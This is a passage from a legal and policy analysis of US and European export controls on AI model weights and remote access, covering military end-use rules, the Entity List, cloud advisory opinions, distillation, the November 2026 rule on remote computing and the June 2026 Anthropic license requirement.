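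4. An adversary that already has a comparable model gains little from a controlled one.
5. Controls have costs, such as lost sales and resentful allies.
6. The government should therefore not control closed weights.

Henderson and colleagues point out that if one equally capable model is open, malicious actors can use it instead of a closed one. BIS accepted much of this reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones.

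Most of the dispute is about the word "comparable". For the uses described in the Chinese military papers and tenders, such as answering questions and sorting intelligence, a model somewhat behind the best is probably good enough. Armies also take a long time to build a model into a vehicle or a command system, and by then the lag will hardly matter. The argument against controls is therefore strong for these uses.

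It is much weaker for cyberattacks. A model that can turn half of a set of flaws into full attacks is much more useful than one that can't turn any, even if open models catch up within the year. Defenders who get the better model first can also find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. How much this helps depends on how quickly they act, and Woodward and Rogoyski worry that advanced models already find flaws faster than organizations can repair them.

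Free weights can also be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up 5.6 terabytes. A national military can afford the machines to run it, while a small criminal group might struggle, although it could rent computing power or use a smaller model. Woodward and Rogoyski also raise the possibility that the Chinese government could restrict the publication of new open models, so adversaries cannot count on a steady supply. Such restrictions would weaken the case against American controls, but the possibility of them is a poor reason to adopt controls now.

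The harm from export controls depends heavily on the kind of control. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that denying access drives customers to Chinese models. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. They also note that Chinese open models had grown from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. But most of that growth came before the June order, and price could explain much of it. They object mainly to cutting customers off from a service. The 2025 control would have let foreign customers keep using closed models over the internet, so it gave them less reason to leave.

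Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to unofficial copies and to providers that nobody oversees. Most of the evidence comes from other areas, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips and a survey about employees using prohibited AI tools. People would probably evade a control on weights too, since a file is easier to smuggle than a chip.

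The argument from foreign availability therefore supports lifting controls only once open models have caught up in the abilities that matter. General benchmarks are a bad guide to that. An open model could match a closed one on them and still be well behind at hacking, and an exemption like the one in 4E091 could then have freed the closed model from controls too early. To do better, BIS would have to test both the closed model and its open rivals on the dangerous tasks.

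## Military end-use and end-user rules

An exporter can send an EAR99 model to most customers without a license. The main exceptions are the end-use controls, two of which deal directly with foreign armed forces. Section 744.21 of the EAR covers military end uses and end users in general, and section 744.22 covers military intelligence. The outcome of most AI cases depends on which items each section covers. For China, section 744.21 applies only to items on a special list, which has no entry for general-purpose AI models, while section 744.22 applies to every item subject to the EAR.

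### Foreign militaries in general

Under Section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item is at least partly for a military end use in Russia or Belarus, or for a Russian or Belarusian military end user. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, an exporter needs a license on the same grounds only if BIS also lists the item in Supplement No. 2 to Part 744.

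BIS defines both "military end use" and "military end user" broadly. A military end use includes building an item into something on the USML or into the military items on the Commerce list. It also includes anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, maintenance, repair, development or production of those items. A model that schedules repairs for fighter jets therefore has a military end use, even if it isn't installed in a jet. The definition sets no minimum contribution, so even a slight improvement to the schedule counts.

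Military end users include the armed services, the national guard, the national police and most government intelligence organizations. They also include any person or company whose work is meant to support military end uses. An army that buys a model to write press releases is still a military end user, even though that use is not military under the definition.

Under the EAR, an exporter can have "knowledge" without being certain. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's client note *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) points out that the definition includes "an awareness of a high probability". A company that suspects its customer is buying for an air force can't protect itself by refusing to ask.

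An exporter that needs a license will probably not get one. BIS reviews applications for China and the other four countries under a presumption of denial. For Russia and Belarus, it has a policy of denial, except for food and medicine, which it considers case by case.

### Whether an AI model is on the list

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces the August 2026 edition of the list, which runs from depleted uranium to marine boilers. Most of the list's software entries cover programs for particular equipment. None of them mentions AI models or weights, but a few could cover some AI products.

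The most awkward entry is ECCN 4D993. It covers software for checking programs, software "allowing the automatic generation of 'source codes'", and operating systems "specially designed for real time processing equipment", meaning computers that must respond within a fixed time. Generating source code is one of the main uses of language models, so a coding model might be on the list if the words about real-time equipment apply only to operating systems. Grammatically, they seem to apply to all three kinds of software, which would exclude a general-purpose model. A developer with Chinese military customers would still be wise to ask BIS.

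Another entry, 5D992, covers some "information security" software. A company that sells its model inside an application with encryption features could therefore have a listed product even though the weights alone are EAR99.

Supplement No. 2 also has entries for navigation, aircraft and ship software. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) explains that many commercial drones and their software can now go to most destinations without a license. To keep them from foreign militaries, BIS recently added some drones and their software to the supplement. A model trained to fly one of these drones could well need a license for export to a Chinese military buyer.

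Section 744.21 would require a company to get a license to sell certain hydraulic fluids to a Chinese tank brigade, but would not require a US developer to get one to send the brigade the weights of its most capable general-purpose model.

This is partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security last expanded the rule substantially for China in 2020, when it was thinking about materials, electronics and telecommunications equipment. *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) added items to the list and extended the rule to military end users in China, citing the country's "widespread civil-military integration". That reasoning applies at least as well to AI models, which civilian and military customers can use unchanged.

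### Military intelligence

In January 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a stricter rule for military intelligence. Under section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is for a military-intelligence end use or end user of certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in Country Groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran and North Korea. Nicaragua is not included. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial.

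A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. BIS names some of them, including Russia's GRU, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. These are only examples within the covered countries, but elsewhere only the organizations BIS names count. A GRU office in Brazil is therefore included, but a Chinese reconnaissance unit there that BIS hasn't named is not.

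The definition of a military-intelligence end use covers only developing, operating or maintaining military items, such as reconnaissance aircraft, that support a military-intelligence organization. But an exporter needs a license if either the end use or the end user meets the relevant definition. Exporting a model to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, therefore requires a license even if the model only answers questions about office supplies.

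BIS puts civilian spy agencies under section 744.21, not section 744.22. For China, section 744.21 covers only listed items, so neither section would require a license to send a general-purpose model to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, unless BIS had specifically imposed a license requirement. This is a serious gap for models that could help with hacking, because a civilian agency can use them for espionage as easily as a military one can.

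Section 744.22 has a counterpart that restricts what people do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) requires Americans to get a license before they support military-intelligence end uses or end users in certain ways. This matters most for open models, because an American engineer who adapts published weights for the GRU may need a license for that work, even though anyone can send the GRU the weights themselves.

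### Weapons of mass destruction and missiles

Some older rules on weapons programs also cover unlisted items. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), an exporter needs a license for anything subject to the EAR that it knows will be used in certain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons activities. It also needs one for anything that will help design, build or operate rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers in certain countries, including China. An exporter therefore needs a license for a general-purpose model that a Chinese institute will use to design a cruise missile, even though section 744.21 does not cover the model.

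If an exporter knows that an item is for a rocket or drone in one of these countries but can't find out the vehicle's range, the missile rule still requires a license. By contrast, under the military and military-intelligence rules, an exporter who has made honest inquiries and found nothing can usually go ahead.

### The Military End-User List and the Entity List

BIS makes some of these judgments itself and publishes a list of names. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list. A listed organization can ask the committee to remove it.

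The Military End-User List names organizations that the committee has found to be military end users of Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua or Venezuela. An exporter needs a license when a listed organization is a party to the transaction, but only for items in Supplement No. 2, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744* specifies. A listing therefore adds no license requirement for a general-purpose model. If a customer in one of these five countries is not listed, the exporter still has to decide whether it meets the definition of a military end user.

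The Entity List is broader and usually stricter. It names organizations that have acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Each entry has its own license requirement and review policy, and the requirement often covers everything subject to the EAR. BIS also uses this list for Russian and Belarusian military end users.

In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, the Chinese AI developer now known as Z.ai, to the Entity List, saying that the company had furthered China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Exporters now need a license to send Z.ai anything subject to the EAR, including an EAR99 model, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The listing restricts only what Z.ai receives, so it did not stop the company from publishing GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Nor does it stop Z.ai from downloading American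 open weights.

| Rule | Countries or organizations | Items | Does the requirement depend on the exporter's knowledge? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.21, listed items | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Supplement No. 2 only | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Section 744.21, all items | Belarus, Russia | Everything subject to the EAR | Yes | Policy of denial, except for food and medicine |
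| Section 744.22 | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and Country Groups E:1 and E:2 | Everything subject to the EAR | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Military End-User List | Named organizations | Supplement No. 2 only | No | Presumption of denial |
| Entity List | Named organizations | Depends on the entry, often everything subject to the EAR | No | Depends on the entry |

### Two attempts to widen the rules

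In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to revise both military rules and to add a new category of customer, "military-support end users" (*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, 2024). A companion proposal dealt with foreign security agencies and Americans who support them.

Neither BIS's December 2024 text of section 744.21 nor its February 2025 text of section 744.22 includes the new category. BIS was still adding entries to Supplement No. 2 in August 2026, which would make little sense if it had already extended section 744.21 to every item for China.

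BIS did adopt a second measure, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. It extended the restrictions on certain listed organizations to their majority-owned affiliates. Without such a rule, a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and an exporter who checks only the name will not find it on the list. In November 2025, BIS suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027.

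For now, an exporter does not need to check a subsidiary of a listed company separately against its parent's entry. The exporter still needs a license if it knows that the subsidiary will pass a model to the parent. This arrangement is especially weak for AI models, because the subsidiary can forward a copy in minutes and keep its own.

### Is-informed letters

Under both military rules, BIS can inform a company that it needs a license for particular transactions because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a forbidden use or user. A notice to a single company is usually called an is-informed letter. It takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and the company must stop even a shipment already on its way.

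Under section 744.21, the notice must come from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or be given at that official's direction. If the notice is oral, BIS must follow it with a written one within two working days. Section 744.22 grants the same power to issue notices without these conditions.

Under section 744.21, BIS can also send a letter requiring a license for "any item", including one that the general rules leave out because it is not in Supplement No. 2. If BIS learned that a US developer was about to send its weights to the Chinese tank brigade, it could stop the transfer by letter that day. It could also require a license for a sale in another country, such as Brazil, if it found an unacceptable risk that the buyer would pass the weights to the Chinese army.

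Most letters have concerned hardware. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China. The government does not publish the letters, but a public rule on the same subject often follows. In June 2026, the department used its power under section 744.22 much more broadly, against two Anthropic models.

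Secrecy helps when a sale is urgent or the evidence comes from intelligence sources. But because a letter is secret, it binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with an equally capable model may know nothing about the risk and can keep selling to the same customer, so letters are a poor way to set policy for a technology that several companies sell, even though they work well for stopping one shipment.

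### The May 2025 statement on training

The rules described so far cover the transfer of finished models. On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the training of models for foreign weapons programs and military intelligence. The BIS *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied the existing end-use rules to chips and cloud services for customers headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

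BIS gave three examples of activities that might need a license. A company might export advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train a model for a Chinese customer. A provider that already has the chips might start using them for that purpose. An American might also provide support or services for the training. In each case, the license requirement depends on knowledge that the model will support weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence end use or end user, so training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not be enough to trigger it.

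BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule. Being listed may be a greater threat than a fine to a data center in Malaysia that depends on American chips.

The statement did not change the regulations, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) argues that it gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger a license requirement. This seems partly right, since a chip seller can't easily claim after a public warning that it never considered the risk. But a general warning about Chinese customers does not make it highly probable that any particular one works for military intelligence, so BIS would still need evidence about that customer.

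To make such evidence harder to miss, BIS issued separate guidance that day listing eleven new red flags for chip sellers. One, according to Hughes Hubbard, is a cloud provider that can't confirm its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also recommended checking whether a data center could power more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, since a site of that size could train large models for other companies. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), BIS also encouraged sellers to get written assurances and to use site visits or outside audits.

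These checks can establish who owns a data center and how large it is, but they are much less useful for predicting how someone will use a model that does not exist yet. A developer may train a general-purpose model for office work and sell it to an intelligence agency a year later. During training, neither the chip seller nor the cloud provider would have known about the future sale, and perhaps the developer wouldn't have either.

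In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a rule that avoids this problem by leaving military purpose out of the test. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new section, 744.24, which requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in the same group of countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS reviews license applications case by case and exempts the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

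A cloud provider can find out where a customer is headquartered and count the chips it rents, but it usually can't tell whether the Chinese military will eventually use the resulting model. A test based on headquarters and chip count is therefore simpler to apply. However, it may require the provider to get a license for a Chinese drug company's harmless research, while an intelligence agency can stay below the threshold by training or running a smaller model.

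### Arms embargoes in Europe and Britain

European controls on unlisted items depend mainly on arms embargoes. Under the common international approach described by SIPRI, exporters may need a license for unlisted software or technology destined for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation follows this pattern but also counts embargoes imposed by the EU and by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. An exporter needs a license if its national authority informs it that an unlisted item may be for a military end use in an embargoed country. An exporter that knows about such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. In the United States, the exporter must decide for itself whether it needs a license and is liable if it decides wrongly.

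The EU also defines military use more narrowly. Its definition mostly covers building an item into military equipment, or using certain equipment to develop, produce or maintain military equipment. It clearly covers a vision model that a manufacturer builds into a missile, but probably not a model that helps an army plan food deliveries.

The American and European rules have opposite weaknesses when applied to a general-purpose model. The EU can control any item, but only for certain uses in embargoed countries. The United States defines military use broadly, but for China, section 744.21 covers only listed items. It is also doubtful whether China counts as embargoed under the EU regulation, because European leaders announced their 1989 arms embargo in a political declaration.

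Britain removed some of these limits in 2022. It extended its control to unlisted items for the armed forces, police and intelligence services of the countries concerned, and added China to those countries. The wider control applies once the government informs the exporter, much like an is-informed letter. This saves companies from having to guess whether a sale is covered, but it works only if officials learn of the sale in time, and they may never learn of a download.

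SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann proposes that governments extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and end users. They would decide based on the risk that someone will divert or misuse an AI model, including for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Brockmann also wants governments to specify which uses should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.

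There is a good case for moving beyond embargoes, because they target whole countries, are often slow and political, and may never have applied to the country whose army misuses a targeting model. But governments have not agreed on which military uses of AI are unacceptable, as Brockmann acknowledges, so exporters in different countries could get different answers about the same customer. Brockmann also accepts that controls can't cover every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting trade. The proposal would work best when a company adapts a model for a particular buyer and so learns what the buyer wants, and would be less effective for a general-purpose model with thousands of customers.

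### What a seller can know

Suppose the US company with the general-purpose model adapts it to plan truck routes and sells the weights to a civilian freight firm that also supplies an army. If the firm is the one in Brazil, which is not a covered country, neither military rule applies unless the company has reason to think the firm will pass the model on to a covered military.

If the freight firm is in China, the company has to look at what the firm does for the army. Delivering spare parts for tanks supports a military item, while delivering vegetables to a barracks does not. A firm that specializes in work like delivering tank parts is probably a military end user. The company could find this out from the firm's website, public tenders or a direct question. But section 744.21 still doesn't require a license, because a route-planning model is not in Supplement No. 2. The answer changes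 if the firm is on the Entity List, if the company knows that the model is for a military-intelligence unit, or if BIS sends a letter.

If the firm is in Russia, the company needs a license as soon as it knows about the tank parts, and it will almost certainly not get one. The model's accuracy makes no difference in any of these cases. Even an excellent route planner for the Chinese firm usually doesn't need a license.

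A university with a defense laboratory is harder to classify because it does many kinds of work. Suppose a Chinese university wants the weights for use in all its departments, and one of its laboratories develops missile guidance systems. The company should first check the Entity List, which may name the laboratory or the whole university. If neither is listed, the definition of a military end user is little help. It covers an organization whose "actions or functions" are meant to support military end uses, but does not specify how much of a university's work must be military for the whole institution to count.

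For a general-purpose model, the use matters more than that question. If the company knows that the laboratory will use the model to design missiles with a range of 300 kilometers or more, it needs a license under the missile rule. If the laboratory will use it to develop a reconnaissance drone for the army's intelligence service, the company probably needs one under section 744.22. The company can look up the laboratory's published papers and ask the university not to share the model with the laboratory. Once the university has the weights, though, the company has no practical way to check whether it complies, because the company's records won't show whether the literature department has copied them to the missile engineers.

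The third customer is an anonymous subscriber who buys online access with a prepaid card, signs up with a new email address and uses a connection that hides their location. Even if access counts as an export, the company can't check an unnamed customer against any list. It also has no particular reason to suspect military use, since millions of ordinary people value their privacy. It would therefore be hard to show that the company was aware of a high probability that the subscriber worked for the GRU.

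The list-based license requirements are stricter because they apply regardless of what the exporter knows. If the subscriber is an engineer at a company on the Entity List, the requirement still applies, though good faith may reduce the penalty. A provider that wants to be safe has to identify its customers, at least those who buy large amounts of access.

One advantage of selling access rather than weights is that the company can see the subscriber's requests. A few questions about truck routes would not reveal a military end use, but weeks of questions about repairing the radar on a Russian reconnaissance aircraft may well give the company knowledge of one. The more closely a company monitors its users, therefore, the more transactions it will discover that it has to stop, and the less often it can honestly say that it did not know. BIS's warning against self-blinding limits how far a company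 can benefit from avoiding such knowledge, but the EAR do not require a provider to read its customers' requests.

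## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

Most foreign users of a closed model, including military ones, would send prompts to the provider's server over the internet and get back answers, without ever holding the model's weights. Nearly all the end-use rules restrict exports, reexports and transfers, so a provider has to know whether a subscription counts as any of these before it can apply the rules to its customers. BIS had long advised companies that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, but the Commerce Department assumed that it was in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

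### The argument that a prompt exports nothing

Suppose an employee of the Brazilian logistics firm logs in to the American company's model during a trip to Miami. Nothing leaves the country, so the only possible export is a deemed one. The case against that has three premises:

1. Under section 734.13 of the EAR, a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code to a foreign person.
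2. A release must reveal the technology or source code to that person.
3. Someone who sends a prompt sees the answer, but not the model's weights or code.

If all three are true, the company has not exported the model to the employee. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about the June letter, reaches this conclusion and calls the opposite reading "a considerable stretch".

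If weights are more like object code than technology, the company could even show them to the employee in Miami without making a deemed export, because section 734.13 expressly excludes object code.

The second premise depends on the definition of a release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or software is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares technology or source code in speech or writing. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a person who briefly sees a machine has not necessarily learned how to build it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say "actually" reveals, but BIS thought the meaning was already clear. So if a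 foreign engineer has permission to open the weights file, no release occurs until they open it.

BIS also requires anyone who uses a password to release technology, to themselves or another person, to have the same authorization as an exporter. If a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker, not the victim, is responsible for the release. A subscriber's password is different because it lets the subscriber run the model without opening the weights. The ITAR have a similar rule, but CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56 Release* requires that the password let a foreign person access, view or possess unencrypted technical data.

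When the employee returns to São Paulo, the company transmits only the model's answer out of the United States. Section 734.13 also covers transmitting an item out of the country, so this might be an ordinary export if the answer were subject to the EAR. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that does not meet the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR, and a delivery route does not meet it. An answer could contain controlled technical information, but sending it would still not export the model.

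### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS has applied similar reasoning to cloud computing since 2009. That January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that had asked about renting out computing power that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The Bureau added that the provider was not the exporter of any results the customer took away, and did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

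The opinion had two limits. If the provider sent customers unpublished manuals or gave them technical instruction, it might be exporting technology. Also, under section 744.6, Americans need a license for services that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS has since extended section 744.6 to support for foreign military intelligence, so a US company that knows its subscriber works for the GRU probably needs a license even if none of the subscriber's prompts counts as an export.

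In January 2011 BIS issued a second opinion, on the foreign staff who maintain cloud systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), providers did not need deemed export licenses for them. The opinion is of limited help to an AI developer because it was about customers' data on a provider's machines, while the weights on a developer's servers are its own. The developer's foreign engineers can often open those weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that such access is probably a release of technology.

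The third opinion is the closest to the case of a chatbot. A company planned an online store where customers would use applications in the cloud, with all their features, without downloading them. It asked whether foreign government customers would need a license to use certain restricted encryption software this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no software was exported if it was on a server in the United States, so there was no basis for requiring a license.

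The opinion also states that "there may be export of technology in this context". BIS did not explain this, but it probably meant manuals and technical help, as in 2009. The government could still cite the sentence against a provider whose model counts as technology.

None of these opinions settles the question for AI models. The 2009 letter warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the first two opinions covered few scenarios and left most of the compliance burden on users. A provider in 2014 could describe in advance what its software did, which is much harder for a general-purpose model. But companies built their businesses around this advice. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), all three opinions were still on the BIS website on June 30, more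 than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

### Distillation

Distillation is the best reason to think that users may see something of the model. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. If each answer reveals a little of the first model's ability, enough answers might amount to a transfer.

The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, such as DeepSeek, extract capabilities from its models through systematic questioning. Anthropic has a commercial interest in complaining about rivals, but it can see the traffic on its own service. Its logs would be good evidence that someone was collecting answers in bulk, but much weaker evidence of how much a model trained on those answers had learned. Finding that out would require testing that model.

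The essay gives two replies to the argument that distillation makes access a release. One is that being able to distill a model is only potential access, which BIS said in 2016 is not a release. This reply holds for the millions of subscribers who could distill the model and never will, but not for a laboratory that has already done it.

The other reply compares distilling a model to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled programmer can slowly do the latter, yet BIS does not treat giving someone object code inside the United States as a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly. This argument applies to a user in Miami but not to one in Beijing, because sending object code to Beijing is an export of software. For the user in Beijing, the provider has to rely on the simpler point that it never sent the model.

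The laboratory also ends up with a new model whose weights, and possibly architecture, differ from those of the first. The laboratory has copied some of the first model's behavior without learning its weights or how the developer trained it, which looks more like imitating a product than receiving its blueprints.

The government's strongest version of the distillation argument is probably that the answers themselves are technology, which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Several million answers may be exactly what a laboratory needs to produce its model. But this argument would justify only a narrow control. Because the export would be the collection of answers, BIS could require a license for customers it suspects of distilling or for unusually large volumes of use, but the control would not cover the logistics firm's questions about trucks.

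BIS knew about the problem of distillation when it wrote the synthetic data rule for ECCN 4E091, but it did not restrict access through programming interfaces, which is how someone distilling a model would get the training text.

### Whether access is as good as possession

A second argument is that the law should treat remote access to a model the same as possession of its weights because the two are equally dangerous. For example, an intelligence officer looking for flaws in another country's power grid may get answers just as useful from a subscription as from a copy of the weights.

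Remote access to a model is often less dangerous than possession of its weights. Someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, run the model on an isolated military network, and keep it forever. A subscriber depends on a provider that can block requests or close the account. An army would be foolish to build its command system on a service that an American company could switch off during a war, or to send that company its battle plans.

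The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks. An attacker may need the model for only a few hours, reveals little by asking about someone else's software, and can open another account if the provider closes the first. The attacker may already have working code before the provider notices. Remote access with weak safeguards could therefore be nearly as useful to an attacker as having the weights.

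But this is an argument about what the law should cover. In the 2014 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered customers who would get full use of an application without downloading it, and still found no export of software. In the 2016 rule, BIS confirmed that the EAR generally control goods, software and technology, and control services themselves only in a few cases, such as support for weapons programs. The ITAR, by contrast, control services connected with defense articles.

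Other agencies have written rules that expressly restrict online services. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain "cloud-based services". Those sanctions come from a different statute, so BIS can't simply borrow their definitions, but they show that the government can name remote services in a rule without stretching the word "release" to cover them.

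### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS the missing power to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It was still pending in Congress on June 30, according to Mayer Brown.

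Supporters were concerned with advanced chips in the cloud, but a power over remote access to any item subject to the EAR could cover much more. The weights on the American company's servers are subject to the EAR, so with this power BIS could require licenses for some foreign subscribers without showing that a prompt released anything. It would still have to write a rule specifying which models, users or uses the requirement covered.

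Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects a judgment in Congress that BIS needs new authority to regulate remote access. That inference is reasonable, since the House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had the power, but it isn't conclusive. Legislators sometimes write a power into a statute to end a dispute about whether an agency already has it, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the law. BIS's statements to companies in 2009, 2014 and 2016 are stronger evidence, and the bill mainly shows that the House read the law as BIS had.

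### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

BIS had a similar problem with chips. It could stop a company from shipping advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. In October 2023, BIS said it was worried about this and was still considering how to respond, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule restricted some of these rentals, but its withdrawal in May 2025 removed those restrictions.

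*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between Nscale, a British data center company, and Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. Spring used the chips in Norway and provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from selling this kind of access. BIS seems less sure, and according to Morrison Foerster, it makes "contestable assertions" in the November rule about whether earlier deals were legal.

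The rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote for BIS, took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027. Under section 744.24, exporters need a license for chips that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Spring's address in Singapore would therefore not remove the license requirement.

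Data centers have duties too. If one in Norway buys chips to serve local banks and later starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese developer, it needs a license for the change. A data center that was already serving such customers must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because the license must be issued by then, meeting the deadline also depends on how quickly BIS processes applications. The data center must also investigate who owns its customers, directly or indirectly, whereas in 2009 BIS told providers that they did not need to ask a customer's nationality.

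### What counts as significant

BIS counts data centers that share work over a network as one when it applies the threshold of about 760 H100 chips. Suppose a provider rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites. The provider needs a license if the sites share work, because the total of 800 is over the threshold, but not if they operate separately. A B200 counts for more than two H100s, so the chips in Norway would be well over the threshold.

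The test measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, which limits training more than everyday use. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A company that rented 750 of them for a year could perform roughly:

750 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

That is about a tenth of the old threshold for 4E091, so the company could not train one of the largest models this way in a reasonable time, but it could run one. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 70 can hold the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights. A customer below the threshold could therefore keep several copies of Kimi K3 running continuously, which is probably enough for an intelligence unit or a team of hackers. It could also rent more chips from an unconnected provider.

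BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because they do not pose the same threat, but the exemption is hard to apply to ByteDance. It runs one of the world's best-known recommender systems and also trains language models, and the same chips can do both. A data center that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, but the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see its customers' applications.

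### Computing power and models

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule partly by the danger that foreign actors would use advanced models to develop "advanced conventional weapons". This military concern is broader than the one in its May 2025 statement on training, which dealt only with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. However, the license requirement does not depend on any military purpose.

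The rule also avoids the question of whether remote use is an export, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached the license requirement to the chips, which are shipped abroad or put to a new use there. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes its aim as further "aligning" the protections on remote access with the controls on physical shipment. This suggests that not every remote session was already an export. According to the Wiley alert, the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

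The rule affects models only through the chips they run on. When a US developer serves its model from a data center in Malaysia, the rule might apply to that data center if a Chinese customer's requests kept more than 760 H100s busy, though very few customers would use that many. If the developer serves the model from Virginia, nobody has exported the chips, and the rule does not require a license for a Chinese subscriber, whether the subscriber uses the model to plan deliveries or to find flaws in software.

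## The June 2026 license requirement for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government required a license before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 over the internet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement in an is-informed letter to Anthropic, relying partly on section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule. This is the only publicly known case in which US officials have used a military end-use rule against a frontier model.

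### From release to shutdown

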